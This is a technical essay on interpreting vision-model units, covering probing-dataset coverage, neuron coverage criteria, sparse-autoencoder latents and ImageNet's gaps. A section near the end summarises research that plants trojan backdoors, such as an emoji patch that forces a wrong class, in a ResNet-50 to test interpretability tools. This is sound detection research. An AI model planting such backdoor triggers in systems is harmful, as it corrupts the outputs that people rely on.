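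Training data is often unavailable. Few people outside OpenAI have seen the images used to train the original CLIP, for instance. A large pool of other images can replace the training data, as long as it excludes the probing images, but gaps in the pool make coverage look too high. If neither the pool nor the probing dataset contains microscopes, a unit that detects microscopes gets its reference level from the pool's kettles, which activate it only weakly. Kettles in the probing dataset then easily reach that level, so the unit looks covered.

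Optimised images have the opposite bias. Starting from noise or a photograph, an algorithm changes the pixels step by step to raise a unit's activation. The activation can end up far higher than any real picture would produce, which makes good probing datasets look bad. Even crude editing can push activations above those of natural images. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) took the 100 ImageNet images that most activate each channel in the last layer of the classifier VGG19 and pasted a small, strongly activating patch into one corner. The average activation rose by 30%, from 2.98 to 3.88.

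An optimised image may also activate a unit for reasons that have little to do with the unit's usual function. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, cite work by Geirhos and colleagues showing that such images can easily be made misleading. Optimised images are probably most useful as a warning. If the optimised image produces an activation of 50 and the best photograph in any pool produces 2, the unit might respond to something that no pool contains, and it should be examined further.

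Images from a text-to-image model look more natural, but they show only what someone included in a prompt. If no prompt covers a unit's concept, the unit gets a low activation level, as it would with an incomplete image pool. Errors in the generated images can also raise or lower the level.

### Strong, medium and weak activations

Driving a unit to its reference level reveals what it does at the top of its activation range. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a unit's effect on the network occurs there. They set the activation of each ResNet-50 channel to zero, one channel at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation image. They defined a channel's impact on an image as the average of the two changes, each taken as a share of the network's total. They then ranked the images by activation and added up the absolute impacts, starting with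 the highest activation. If every image mattered equally, the top 10% of images would account for 10% of the impact.

| Images with the highest activation | First layer | Last block | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

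The 100 images that CLIP-Dissect uses account for 1.5% of a channel's impact. Each has nearly eight times the impact of an average image, but there are very few of them. The largest share, about 46%, comes from images ranked between the top 10% and the top 50%.

The method probably overstates the importance of weak activations. It sums absolute values, so tiny rises and falls in the loss accumulate instead of cancelling out, and some of them may be noise. But noise seems unlikely to account for most of the other 98.5%.

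For probing, it matters whether a unit responds to the same thing throughout its activation range. Oikarinen and Weng found that channel 140 in the ResNet-50's last block responds to birds throughout, though to different kinds at different strengths. Channel 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. A probing dataset with ski slopes and no dogs would cover channel 136 by the formula above and give it a correct label for its strongest activations, but would not show that it also responds to dogs. If the dataset had dogs and no snow, a method that uses only the top images would probably label the channel "dog", and the only sign that something was missing would be the channel's low ratio to the reference level.

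To address this, they describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2 × "snow" + 1 × "dog", fitted to its activations on all images. Before fitting, they drop every concept that the probing images don't seem to show, keeping only those to which SigLIP gives an average probability of at least 0.5 on their five best images. This filter sets a minimum concept coverage of about five images. The weighted sums predict a ResNet-50's activations on new images better than single labels do, with an average correlation of 0.38 compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, but they still leave most of the variation unexplained.

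In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) instead give each unit several labels, one per range of activation.

1. Collect the unit's non-zero activations over the whole dataset and sort them into five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby values.
2. Take the lowest and highest value in each cluster as the limits of a range.
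3. For each range, mark the image areas where the activation falls within it.
4. Search for the logical formula of up to three concepts, such as "street AND NOT car", whose annotated area has the highest IoU with the marked area.

On a ResNet-18 probed with ADE20K, 93% of 128 units received an "unspecialised" label for their lowest activation range. A typical example is "black OR blue OR grey". The share fell to 37% in the next range up and to 1% or less above that. In a DenseNet-161 layer whose activations can be negative, the unspecialised labels clustered around zero, in the middle range. The method also returns such labels for untrained networks, so they do not show what a unit has learned.

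These uninformative labels also get the highest scores. The average IoU is 0.27 in the lowest activation range and 0.09 in the highest, because weak activations and common colours both cover large areas and overlap regardless of what the unit responds to. Ranking explanations by IoU across ranges therefore puts the least informative ones first.

In the higher ranges, some units respond to increasingly specific versions of one thing, such as streets in particular settings, while others respond to unrelated things. For example, one unit's labels include a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. Mu and Andreas, who introduced logical formulas as unit labels in 2020, judged that 31% of units respond to unrelated concepts in the top range. La Rosa and colleagues put the figure at about 85% across all five ranges. They warn that this judgement is subjective, and using five labels instead of one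 also creates more chances for a mismatch.

Oikarinen and Weng object that five formulas of three concepts make 15 concepts per unit, which is hard to understand. A more basic problem for measuring coverage is that the clusters come from the probing dataset, so every unit whose activations vary at all gets five ranges, however weak the strongest is. Unit C in the example would have five ranges between 0 and 1, and its highest range would end at a fifth of its reference level.

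The solution is to fix the ranges from the reference source and count how many the probing images reach. Software testers have done this since 2018.

### Neuron coverage in software testing

Programmers judge a set of tests partly by its code coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. This is nearly useless for neural networks. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of the systems they tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code while activating less than 10% of the neurons. They proposed neuron coverage instead:

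$$\mathrm{NCov}(T) = \frac{\left|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t\}\right|}{|N|}$$

where $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the set of test inputs and $t$ a threshold, for example 0. (The printed formula requires a neuron to exceed the threshold on all inputs, but the accompanying text makes clear that one input is enough.)

The DeepXplore program generates test inputs for several networks that do the same job. It alters an image until one network disagrees with the rest, while also trying to activate neurons that no earlier input has activated. Across 15 networks, its inputs reached on average 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of randomly picked inputs. It also found thousands of errors, such as a driving network that turned towards the guardrail when the picture got slightly darker.

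Neuron coverage avoids the flaw in Network Dissection's threshold because $t$ doesn't come from the test inputs. However, using one threshold for all neurons ignores the differences in their scales, and a threshold of 0 is very easy to exceed.

DeepGauge, by Ma and colleagues (2018), measures each neuron's activations against that neuron's own range. As *TensorFuzz* (2018) describes it, *k-multisection coverage* divides the range of values that a neuron showed during training into $k$ sections and counts the sections that the test inputs reach. *Boundary coverage* counts how often test inputs push neurons outside that range, and *strong neuron activation coverage* considers only the upper limit. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) compare six such criteria in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*.

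If each reference level is the unit's highest training activation and each range starts at 0, the four units from the example show how much the criteria can differ.

| Criterion | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Top 0.5% of the probing dataset itself | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% |
| k-multisection coverage, $k = 4$ | at most 69% |
| Unit coverage, 80% of the reference level | 50% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 25% |

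The 69% is the share of quarters reached across all the ranges. A and B can reach all four quarters, D two and C one, which makes 11 of 16. For probing, k-multisection coverage is the most useful addition to unit coverage because it shows how far into a unit's range the images reach. The bottom section deserves little weight if most units have only unspecialised labels there.

Evidence is poor for testers' hope that inputs with higher coverage would reveal more errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that DeepXplore and similar programs found errors because they searched for adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network, and that coverage contributed little. Adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that the coverage criteria define, whereas natural images occupy very little of it. *There is Limited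 Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that coverage has only a limited correlation with a network's robustness.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the idea more directly. They added a term that rewards higher neuron coverage to projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that alters an image in small steps to increase the network's error. This made the tests worse, as those with higher coverage found fewer errors, used less natural images and produced wrong answers that favoured certain classes.

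Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, studied the effect of training a network on the generated tests. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), coverage increased but the quality of the networks did not, and a coverage-driven generator was less effective than PGD. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, critically review a newer criterion that works layer by layer and accounts for the distribution of activations.

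These results are evidence against using neuron coverage to find errors, but a probing dataset has a different purpose. A low ratio still means that the images haven't shown what strongly activates a unit, whether or not the network makes mistakes there. Of Harel-Canada and colleagues' findings, the one about unnatural images does apply to probing datasets. Adding images only to raise unit coverage will tend to produce strange pictures that activate many units and that nobody can name.

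### Dead latents and unreached ones

The formula also works for the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but inactive latents are harder to interpret than inactive neurons. Some latents fail during training and never fire again on any input, while others work properly but respond to something the probing images don't show. Both kinds return zero on every probing image, so distinguishing them requires checking whether they fire on the SAE's training data.

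| Fires on the SAE's training images | Fires on the probing images | Status |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | reached |
| yes | no | unreached |
| no | no | dead, as far as anyone can tell |
| no | yes | rare, and worth inspecting |

If the probing images don't activate a live latent strongly enough, the training images that activate it most show which pictures to add. Dead latents shouldn't count against the probing dataset, because no added picture would activate them. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents, of which 1,500 are dead and 6,000 fire strongly enough on the probing images. Coverage is 60% of all latents but 71% of the live ones. The second figure describes the images better, and reporting the number of dead latents with it keeps a badly trained SAE from looking good.

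Published scores don't always distinguish dead latents from unreached ones. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) measures whether the images that activate a latent also activate similar sets of other latents. A latent that no test image activates scores 0, whether it is dead or would activate on other images. The paper averages only the non-zero scores, so inactive latents don't lower the averages, but the results also leave those latents out.

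Filus and Pokuciński do use an external reference level: they count a latent as active on a test image if its activation exceeds its mean on the SAE's training data. This level is very low for a sparse latent. If a latent fires on 1% of the training images with an average strength of 5, its mean is 0.05, so it counts as active on a test image at about a hundredth of its usual strength. That may suit their purpose, but a coverage measurement needs a higher level, such as the mean over only the training images on which the latent fires.

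SAE latents appear inactive on a set of images more often than neurons do, for two reasons. Many latents respond to rare things, which even 50,000 random images can easily miss. Many SAEs also keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents per image (10, 32 or 64 in Filus and Pokuciński's experiments) and set the rest to zero, so a latent can respond to an image and still return zero. The values before this cutoff show whether that has happened.

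A probing dataset could activate every SAE latent and still not cover the whole model. An SAE learns from the activations that its training images produce. If those images include no microscopes, nothing trains it to form a microscope latent, and no probing dataset can reveal that the latent is missing. Neurons don't have this problem, because they are part of the model and exist regardless of the SAE's training images.

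SAEs may also recover rare concepts poorly, although the evidence is indirect. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations by adding up known directions, trained SAEs on a million of these activations, and checked whether the latents matched the directions. With 3,072 equally common directions, a standard type of SAE recovered them almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, but the similarity fell to 0.18 with 12,288 directions. Recovery also got much worse when some directions were far more common than others, as concepts are in real images. The rare directions probably account for much of this loss. If so, even a dataset that activates every latent may miss some concepts, mostly rare ones. Their proposed method, which optimises the latents separately for each input, recovered nearly all directions in every artificial setting.

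Duplicates also distort the count. Choi and colleagues count a latent as used only if it is neither dead nor a near copy of another. The same rule makes sense for unit coverage, because otherwise ten copies of a "sky" latent would count as ten covered units.

### Secondary causes and encoded absences

A unit can reach its reference level even if the dataset contains only some of the things it responds to. If a unit responds equally strongly to windmills and closets, a dataset of house interiors can cover it fully without containing any windmills. Mu and Andreas's 31% figure suggests that this is common even among the strongest activations. If the unit's top reference images include windmills and its top probing images don't, the dataset lacks something that the unit responds to, even though the ratio is close to 1.

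A unit's response to something missing from an image is harder to notice. Hesse and colleagues say that a unit *encodes the absence* of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. A network can do this with a negative connection to the unit from a detector of the concept, plus a source of positive activation for that connection to reduce. For example, a unit for Irish setters may add evidence from setter-like ears and fur and subtract evidence from the snouts of other breeds.

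To find out how common this is, they took the 100 ImageNet validation images that most activate each channel or neuron in the last layer of three classifiers. They pasted a 48 × 48 patch into a random corner of each image (probably 224 × 224 pixels) and measured the activation again. The patch was either random, one that strongly activates the unit, or one of the eight that activate it least.

| Classifier | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
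|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, the least activating patches removed about two thirds of the activation, while random patches removed about a tenth. The difference was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

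These counts are less striking than they look. Hesse and colleagues chose the patches because they give the lowest activations, so we would expect them to lower the activation more than random ones. Part of the fall may also come from the pasted corner itself, where strongly negative values can reduce the channel's average without changing its response to the rest of the picture. This applies especially to the transformer, for which they recorded the lowest value at any position.

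Their test on the network's answers is more informative. For each validation image that the ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important channel in the second-to-last layer and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches along the image's border. The answer changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing the snout of another dog breed is also direct evidence for that breed. When they allowed the patches only to lower activations, the answer changed for 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Encoded absences therefore affect the network's answers, but direct evidence for other classes explains most of the 84%.

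A "NOT" in a channel's label doesn't show that the concept inhibits the channel. In VGG19, when a channel's logical formula contained "NOT" some concept, pasting in a patch of that concept lowered the channel's activation no more than a random patch did (2.51 compared with 2.53). A formula such as "street AND NOT car" only records that the channel's active areas don't overlap with the cars in the probing images, and the cars may have no influence on the channel.

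An experiment with skin images shows what a probing dataset can miss this way. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. A standard correction discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign". The corrected network still classified only 17% of malignant lesions correctly when a patch was added, because it had also learned to treat a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". Discouraging that as well raised the figure to 43%. Malignant lesions without patches would activate the "malignant" output strongly and give it full unit coverage, but those images would not show that the output depends on the missing patch.

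Adding a lower reference level, such as the value that only 0.1% of training images fall below, lets unit coverage catch some of these cases. A unit is then fully covered only if some probing images exceed its upper level and others fall below its lower one, much as in DeepGauge's boundary coverage. The activations must be measured before the ReLU, the step in many networks that replaces negative values with zero, because afterward an image that suppresses a unit can't be distinguished from one that has no effect on it. A very low value still doesn't show which part of the image caused it, and identifying the cause requires pairs of images that differ only in the suspected concept.

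## What ImageNet leaves unprobed

Many of the experiments described so far used ImageNet as the probing dataset. ImageNet's makers chose 1,000 categories and then searched for pictures of them, so other concepts appear in its 1,281,167 training images only as often as they happen to occur in pictures of those categories. Another million images collected in the same way would have mostly the same gaps.

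### How the images were chosen

The full ImageNet has 14.2 million images sorted under 21,841 entries from WordNet. When interpretability researchers say "ImageNet", they usually mean ImageNet-1k, a subset made for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the subset was built.

1. Choose 1,000 classes, none of which is a subcategory of another. The first list was a random draw from ImageNet's entries, minus the obscure ones. In 2011 the organisers changed 321 classes, removing some, such as "New Zealand beach", because nobody could draw a clear box around them. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, which brought the number of breeds to 120.
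2. Enter each class name and its synonyms into several image search engines, in English and in translation.
3. Ask online workers whether each image contains the class, and keep the images that get a convincing majority.

Each ImageNet image has one label. In the validation set, 6,000 of the 50,000 images are labelled with a dog breed. The labelled object fills 35.8% of the image on average, compared with 24.1% in the Pascal dataset.

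ImageNet's existing labels are also less reliable than they first seemed. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images and found 5 errors. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. They found that 3.8% of the images contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes, and about 8% show a different class from the one labelled. Their check was probably much stricter, since they rewrote class definitions and compared lookalike species with expert-verified photographs. They traced one photo labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a biologist in Utah and relabelled it as a sidewinder. Concept counts based on class labels are therefore likely to contain errors, perhaps most of all for wildlife.

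### Missing labels and missing pictures

A concept can appear in thousands of ImageNet images without having a class of its own. Faces are the best-documented case. Only three ImageNet classes are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) ran a face detector over all 1,431,093 training, validation and test images and had online workers correct the results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, 17% of the total.

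Faces appear in 58.9% of images in clothing classes and 47.6% in musical instrument classes, but in only 1.7% of bird images. A face unit and a clothing unit will therefore share many of their top images.

Yang and colleagues counted the faces in ImageNet but didn't sort them by kind of person, so their audit can't show whether ImageNet has enough pictures of old people, angry people or nurses. ImageNet does have a "bridegroom" class, but Choi and Lim found that its images are associated with East Asian cultural settings, so they may be a poor test of whether a unit responds to weddings in general.

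Unlabelled objects are common. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of validation images show objects from more than one ImageNet class. One image labelled "computer mouse" also contains a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone, a T-shirt, a hooded sweatshirt and a window shade. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) estimates the share at about 16%, based on an older relabelling, and cites 30% from a separate sample of 1,000 images. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers 625 of the classes, gives roughly 40%.

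Much of the variation probably comes from how thoroughly the annotators searched each image. Volkov and colleagues began by labelling every visible object, but later labelled only those that stand out at first sight, because some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide. All of these estimates leave out objects outside the 1,000 classes, so they understate how much unlabelled content the images contain.

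Written text is harder to assess. Among the 31,448 validation images with a single correct label, Volkov and colleagues marked 284 (0.9%) in which the object can be identified only by reading something, and another 410 (1.3%) in which the object is a toy, a drawing or some other imitation. The first figure leaves out every shop sign and bottle label that isn't needed to recognise the object, so pictures containing some writing must be more common. Pictures in which the writing is the main subject are probably rare.

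Scenes mostly appear as backgrounds. A few classes are places, such as "pier" and "barbershop", but the organisers removed others in 2011 for the reason given above. The labelling process left almost no room for abstract themes, because workers voted on whether an image contained a particular thing. Music is represented through 26 classes of instrument, but no similar group of objects represents death.

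No ImageNet class is a type of medical scan or satellite image, and the search terms used to collect the images were unlikely to return any. The available evidence on this gap is indirect. Choi and Lim's sparse autoencoder, trained on ImageNet images, also works on food and scene photographs, but for blood cells and mammograms they cite separate autoencoders that other groups have made.

| Content | ImageNet-1k classes | In the pictures |
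|---|---|---|
| Faces | three classes of people | 17% of images |
| Objects identifiable only by reading | none as such | about 0.9% of single-label validation images |
| Toys, drawings and other imitations | few | about 1.3% of single-label validation images |
| Scenes | few | common as backgrounds, but uncounted |
| Abstract themes | none | mostly through related objects, uncounted |
| Medical scans and satellite images | none | probably almost none, uncounted |

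ImageNet already contains faces, so to probe for them a researcher needs only labels, or a method such as CLIP-Dissect that doesn't use labels. It has no satellite images, so no change to the vocabulary will help there. Its pictures also date from 2012 or earlier, so newer versions of familiar things, such as current phones, are missing even where a class exists.

### Models trained on other images

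How much these gaps matter depends on the model. A classifier trained only on ImageNet had no training images labelled as satellite images, so it is unlikely to have a unit for them, and leaving them out of the probing set loses little. (Its units will still respond in some way to satellite images, but those responses concern how the model handles unfamiliar inputs.) CLIP and DINOv3, a more recent network that learns from images without captions, were trained on far larger collections, so they may have units for things that rarely appear in ImageNet.

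SigLIP2, a successor to the CLIP-like SigLIP, correctly classifies 96.5% of the images that require reading, compared with 89.1% of all single-label images. EfficientNetV2, a conventional classifier, does worse on the images that require reading, with 82.0% compared with 88.8%. The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because only 284 images require reading. Still, SigLIP2 apparently makes good use of writing and EfficientNetV2 doesn't, so a dataset with little writing leaves more of SigLIP2 unexamined.

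In the classic example, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons in CLIP's image network, a ResNet-50 according to *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023). Some neurons responded to the same concept in photographs, drawings and pictures of its written name. The first they found responded to Spider-Man, and others responded to regions of the world, emotions, mental health or Donald Trump. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) cites later work by Ghiasi and colleagues that found CLIP features for death and for music whose top images had no visual similarity.

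None of these concepts is an ImageNet class. ImageNet does have several spider classes, so if the Spider-Man neuron also responds somewhat to ordinary spiders, probing it with ImageNet images could easily produce the label "spider". That label would look sensible, and nothing in the images would contradict it.

The methods Goh and colleagues used to find these neurons also show what broader probing involves. They noticed the Spider-Man neuron by looking at *dataset examples*, the images in a collection that activate a neuron most. This worked only because the collection contained Spider-Man. For the region, Trump and mental-health neurons, one team member labelled more than 1,500 images by hand and plotted how the mix of subjects changed with activation strength. The plots sometimes showed a distinct break between medium and strong activations. Another member probed the network with a dataset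 made entirely of pictures of dictionary words, which are scarce in ImageNet.

That was five years ago, and researchers still use ImageNet to study models of this kind. Choi and Lim's autoencoder was trained only on CLIP's activations for ImageNet images, so it may well lack a Spider-Man latent. Its success on food and scene photographs doesn't show how many latents are missing.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts from ImageNet and then searches for concepts outside it. For each unit, LINE takes the five ImageNet classes with the highest activations and five random ones. A language model uses these to propose a new concept, and a text-to-image model generates images of it. The concept's score is the unit's average activation on those images. The process repeats ten times. In one example, a unit initially labelled "pool table" responds more strongly to "weightlifting".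 On average, about a quarter of the concepts LINE found were absent from the predefined vocabularies.

That example may reflect a gap in ImageNet's class names more than in its images. ImageNet has classes for barbells and dumbbells, so its images probably show some weightlifting, but no class is named for the activity because the classes are objects.

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with two other labelling methods, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. For each label, they generated images and measured how well the unit given that label separated them from reference images. The table gives the average AUC over 100 units per model.

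| Model | Training images | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-18 | Places365 (scenes) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 (scenes) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| DINOv3 | LVD-1689M (not public) | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

LINE's advantage is not consistently larger for models trained on images outside ImageNet, as we would expect if it came mainly from reaching concepts that ImageNet lacks. Its lead over the better of the other two methods is 0.18 for DINOv3, but it is nearly as large (0.15) for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and it is smaller for the scene classifiers than for ImageNet classifiers of the same design. The type of network may matter more than the training data. The comparison also changes the words,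 the images and the search method at once. A high AUC shows only that a unit responds to the concept on its label, so the unit could respond far more strongly to something that no method tried.

### Features nobody thought to sample

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue more generally against relying on datasets, because a dataset can show how a model behaves only on features the user can sample in advance. Failures in use often come from features that nobody sampled, and finding those is one of the main reasons to want interpretability tools. They add that if a user has images that trigger the failure, looking at the model's answers on them may be as informative as using an interpretability tool.

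The first point applies fully to hidden units, because a unit's label summarises its behaviour on the probing images, and applying that label to other images is a guess. The second point is weaker here, because a model's answers don't show what a hidden unit responds to.

They favour an alternative called *feature synthesis*, which builds images from scratch to produce a chosen output. To test such tools, they needed flaws with a known cause, so they planted 12 *trojans* in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a planted association between a trigger in the image and a wrong answer. They trained the network for two more passes over ImageNet after altering 1 in 3,000 images for each patch or style trojan and about 1 in 1,500 for each natural-object trojan.

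| Type of trigger | Triggers | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Object already in the image | fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

For example, the network classifies an image with the smiley emoji as a bullfrog and an image in the style of elephant skin as ice cream. Half of the patch and style trojans work only on images of one class, such as a strawberry on a red wolf, to reflect that real failures can also come from unusual combinations. On clean validation images, the network's accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

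Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution tools, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the model's output. The test images already contained the patch triggers, an advantage a real user wouldn't have. The researchers ran the tools on a ResNet-50 and a VGG19 and measured how well each tool's map matched the patch's true position. Most tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, beat it consistently.

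The next test covered seven existing synthesis methods and two new ones, this time without any images of the triggers. For each method, 100 people looked at the synthesised images and picked the trigger from eight options, so chance accuracy was 12.5%. Even with the best methods, people picked correctly less than 50% of the time on average. Three of the seven existing methods showed no convincing success, and no method could recover the style triggers. People did best when shown the output of all nine methods together, though not by a statistically significant margin.

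These results support the argument less directly than they seem to. The attribution tools did badly even on images that contained the trigger, so a lack of coverage can't explain their failure. The benchmark also leaves out methods that label units, such as Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, so it doesn't show how often those would miss a trojan or how much better they would do with the right images. For someone choosing a probing dataset, the more useful result is that the alternative, synthesis, was weak in 2023. It needs no sampling in advance, but people using it chose the right answer to a multiple-choice question less than half the time. Casper and colleagues also think trojans may be much easier to find than real flaws, because planting one creates an unusually strong association.

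One of the two new methods, SNAFUE, still relies partly on a dataset. It synthesises patches that push the network towards a chosen answer, then searches a pool of 265,457 natural images, including ImageNet's validation set and Broden, for those that produce similar activations. It was among the best methods in the benchmark. The images don't need labels, but the pool must contain something close to the trigger.

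### How much the incidental content helps

ImageNet's images show far more than its 1,000 classes, and Casper and colleagues' benchmark is good evidence of this. They chose forks, apples, sandwiches and donuts as triggers because none is an ImageNet class. They then used a detector to find training images containing each object and relabelled about 1 in 1,500 of all training images for each one. That is roughly 850 images per object, apart from any detector errors. The true number of images with forks could be higher, because they adjusted the detector's threshold to reach that share.

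A unit may also respond to images that only resemble its concept, which is why CLIP-Dissect could name some dog-breed units without any pictures of dogs. SNAFUE offers similar evidence. It took nine cases from earlier work in which pasting one picture into another fools an ImageNet classifier, and for each one it found natural images in its pool that also work. Ordinary collections therefore contained the pictures needed to fool the classifier, but not the pasted combinations.

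Yang and colleagues found similar evidence. They trained networks on ImageNet with every detected face blurred or covered, and these networks later learned to recognise facial attributes about as well as networks trained on the original images. But the later training used unobscured faces, so the networks could have learned about faces then.

A label can still omit a concept that appears in the images. If forks are as common in the 50,000 validation images as among the relabelled training images, about 33 validation images contain one. The fork trojan works 31% of the time, so the network would classify about 10 of those images as cicadas. The validation set also has 50 images labelled "cicada". A labelling method would therefore label that output unit "cicada", which is correct, and only someone looking through the individual images would notice the forks. Even that wouldn't reveal the smiley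 emoji trigger, because the clean images have no such patches.

Measurements could settle how far the reply holds for a model such as DINOv3. Researchers could set each unit's reference level from a much broader pool of images and see how close ImageNet's best images come to it. ImageNet's incidental content is enough for most purposes if nearly all units reach at least 80% of that level, but not if a third of them stay below 40%. Gaps in the broader pool would inflate coverage, so a finding of low coverage would be more convincing than one of high coverage.

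A low ratio alone doesn't prove that a label is wrong, since a weak response to a related image can still point to the right word. To check the units with low ratios, someone would have to label each one once with ImageNet and once with the broader pool, then test both labels on images from neither. Yang and colleagues' face annotations make an easier test possible for one concept. Someone could find CLIP's face units, remove or cover the faces in ImageNet, and see which units keep their labels.

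Researchers could use trojans to measure how many incidental examples a labelling method needs. They could plant a trigger in a model, add 0, 1, 10 or 100 pictures of it to the probing dataset, and record how many are needed before the trigger appears in the label of a unit that responds to it. The planted association would probably be stronger than a natural one, so the result would be a lower limit on the number of examples needed for natural associations.

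## How labels change when the probing images change

A gap in the probing images does harm only if it changes the labels. The simplest way to check whether it does is to label the same model twice with different images. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this in 2022 with a ResNet-18 that sorts pictures into the 365 scene classes of the Places365 dataset. They explained the model once with the 19,733 ADE20K images in Broden and once with Broden's 10,103 Pascal images.

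Pascal and ADE20K show the same kinds of places differently. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, whereas ADE20K's show the whole bedroom. People also appear in Pascal's pictures of tree farms but not in ADE20K's.

### One classifier explained with ADE20K and with Pascal

To explain a scene class, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's answer from the concepts annotated in each image. A penalty pushes most of the concepts' weights to zero, and the concepts with the largest remaining weights form the explanation. These are four of the ten randomly chosen classes for which they print results:

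| Scene class | Explanation from ADE20K | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

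The two explanations share one concept in eight of the ten classes and none in the other two. "Dog" probably appears in the corn field explanation because dogs are much more common in Pascal (12.0% of images) than in ADE20K (0.5%), which gives the regression more chances to find a link between dogs and outdoor scenes.

Network Dissection's labels changed too. In the last hidden layer, 123 units scored above the 0.04 cut-off on both datasets, and only about a fifth of them received exactly the same word both times. The number with very different labels is 60 in the main text and 69 in the supplement. The supplement lists all 69 units, so its figure is easier to check, but the line between "similar" and "very different" is a matter of judgement. For example, "computer" and "TV monitor" count as similar, but "desk" and "TV monitor" count as different.

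| Unit | Label from ADE20K | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 435 | runway | 0.072 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV monitor | 0.086 |

Unit 386 probably detects buses whichever images are used, and only the wording of its label changes. The experiment therefore changes the vocabulary along with the images. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted obvious synonyms as similar, which removes the most visible differences in wording.

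A unit that responds to both pool tables and horses could correctly receive either label. To test whether such units explain the label changes, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed the IoU of both labels on both datasets for each of the 69 units. Only 7 units scored above 0.04 for both labels on the same dataset, so the researchers concluded that units responding to several concepts don't explain the changes.

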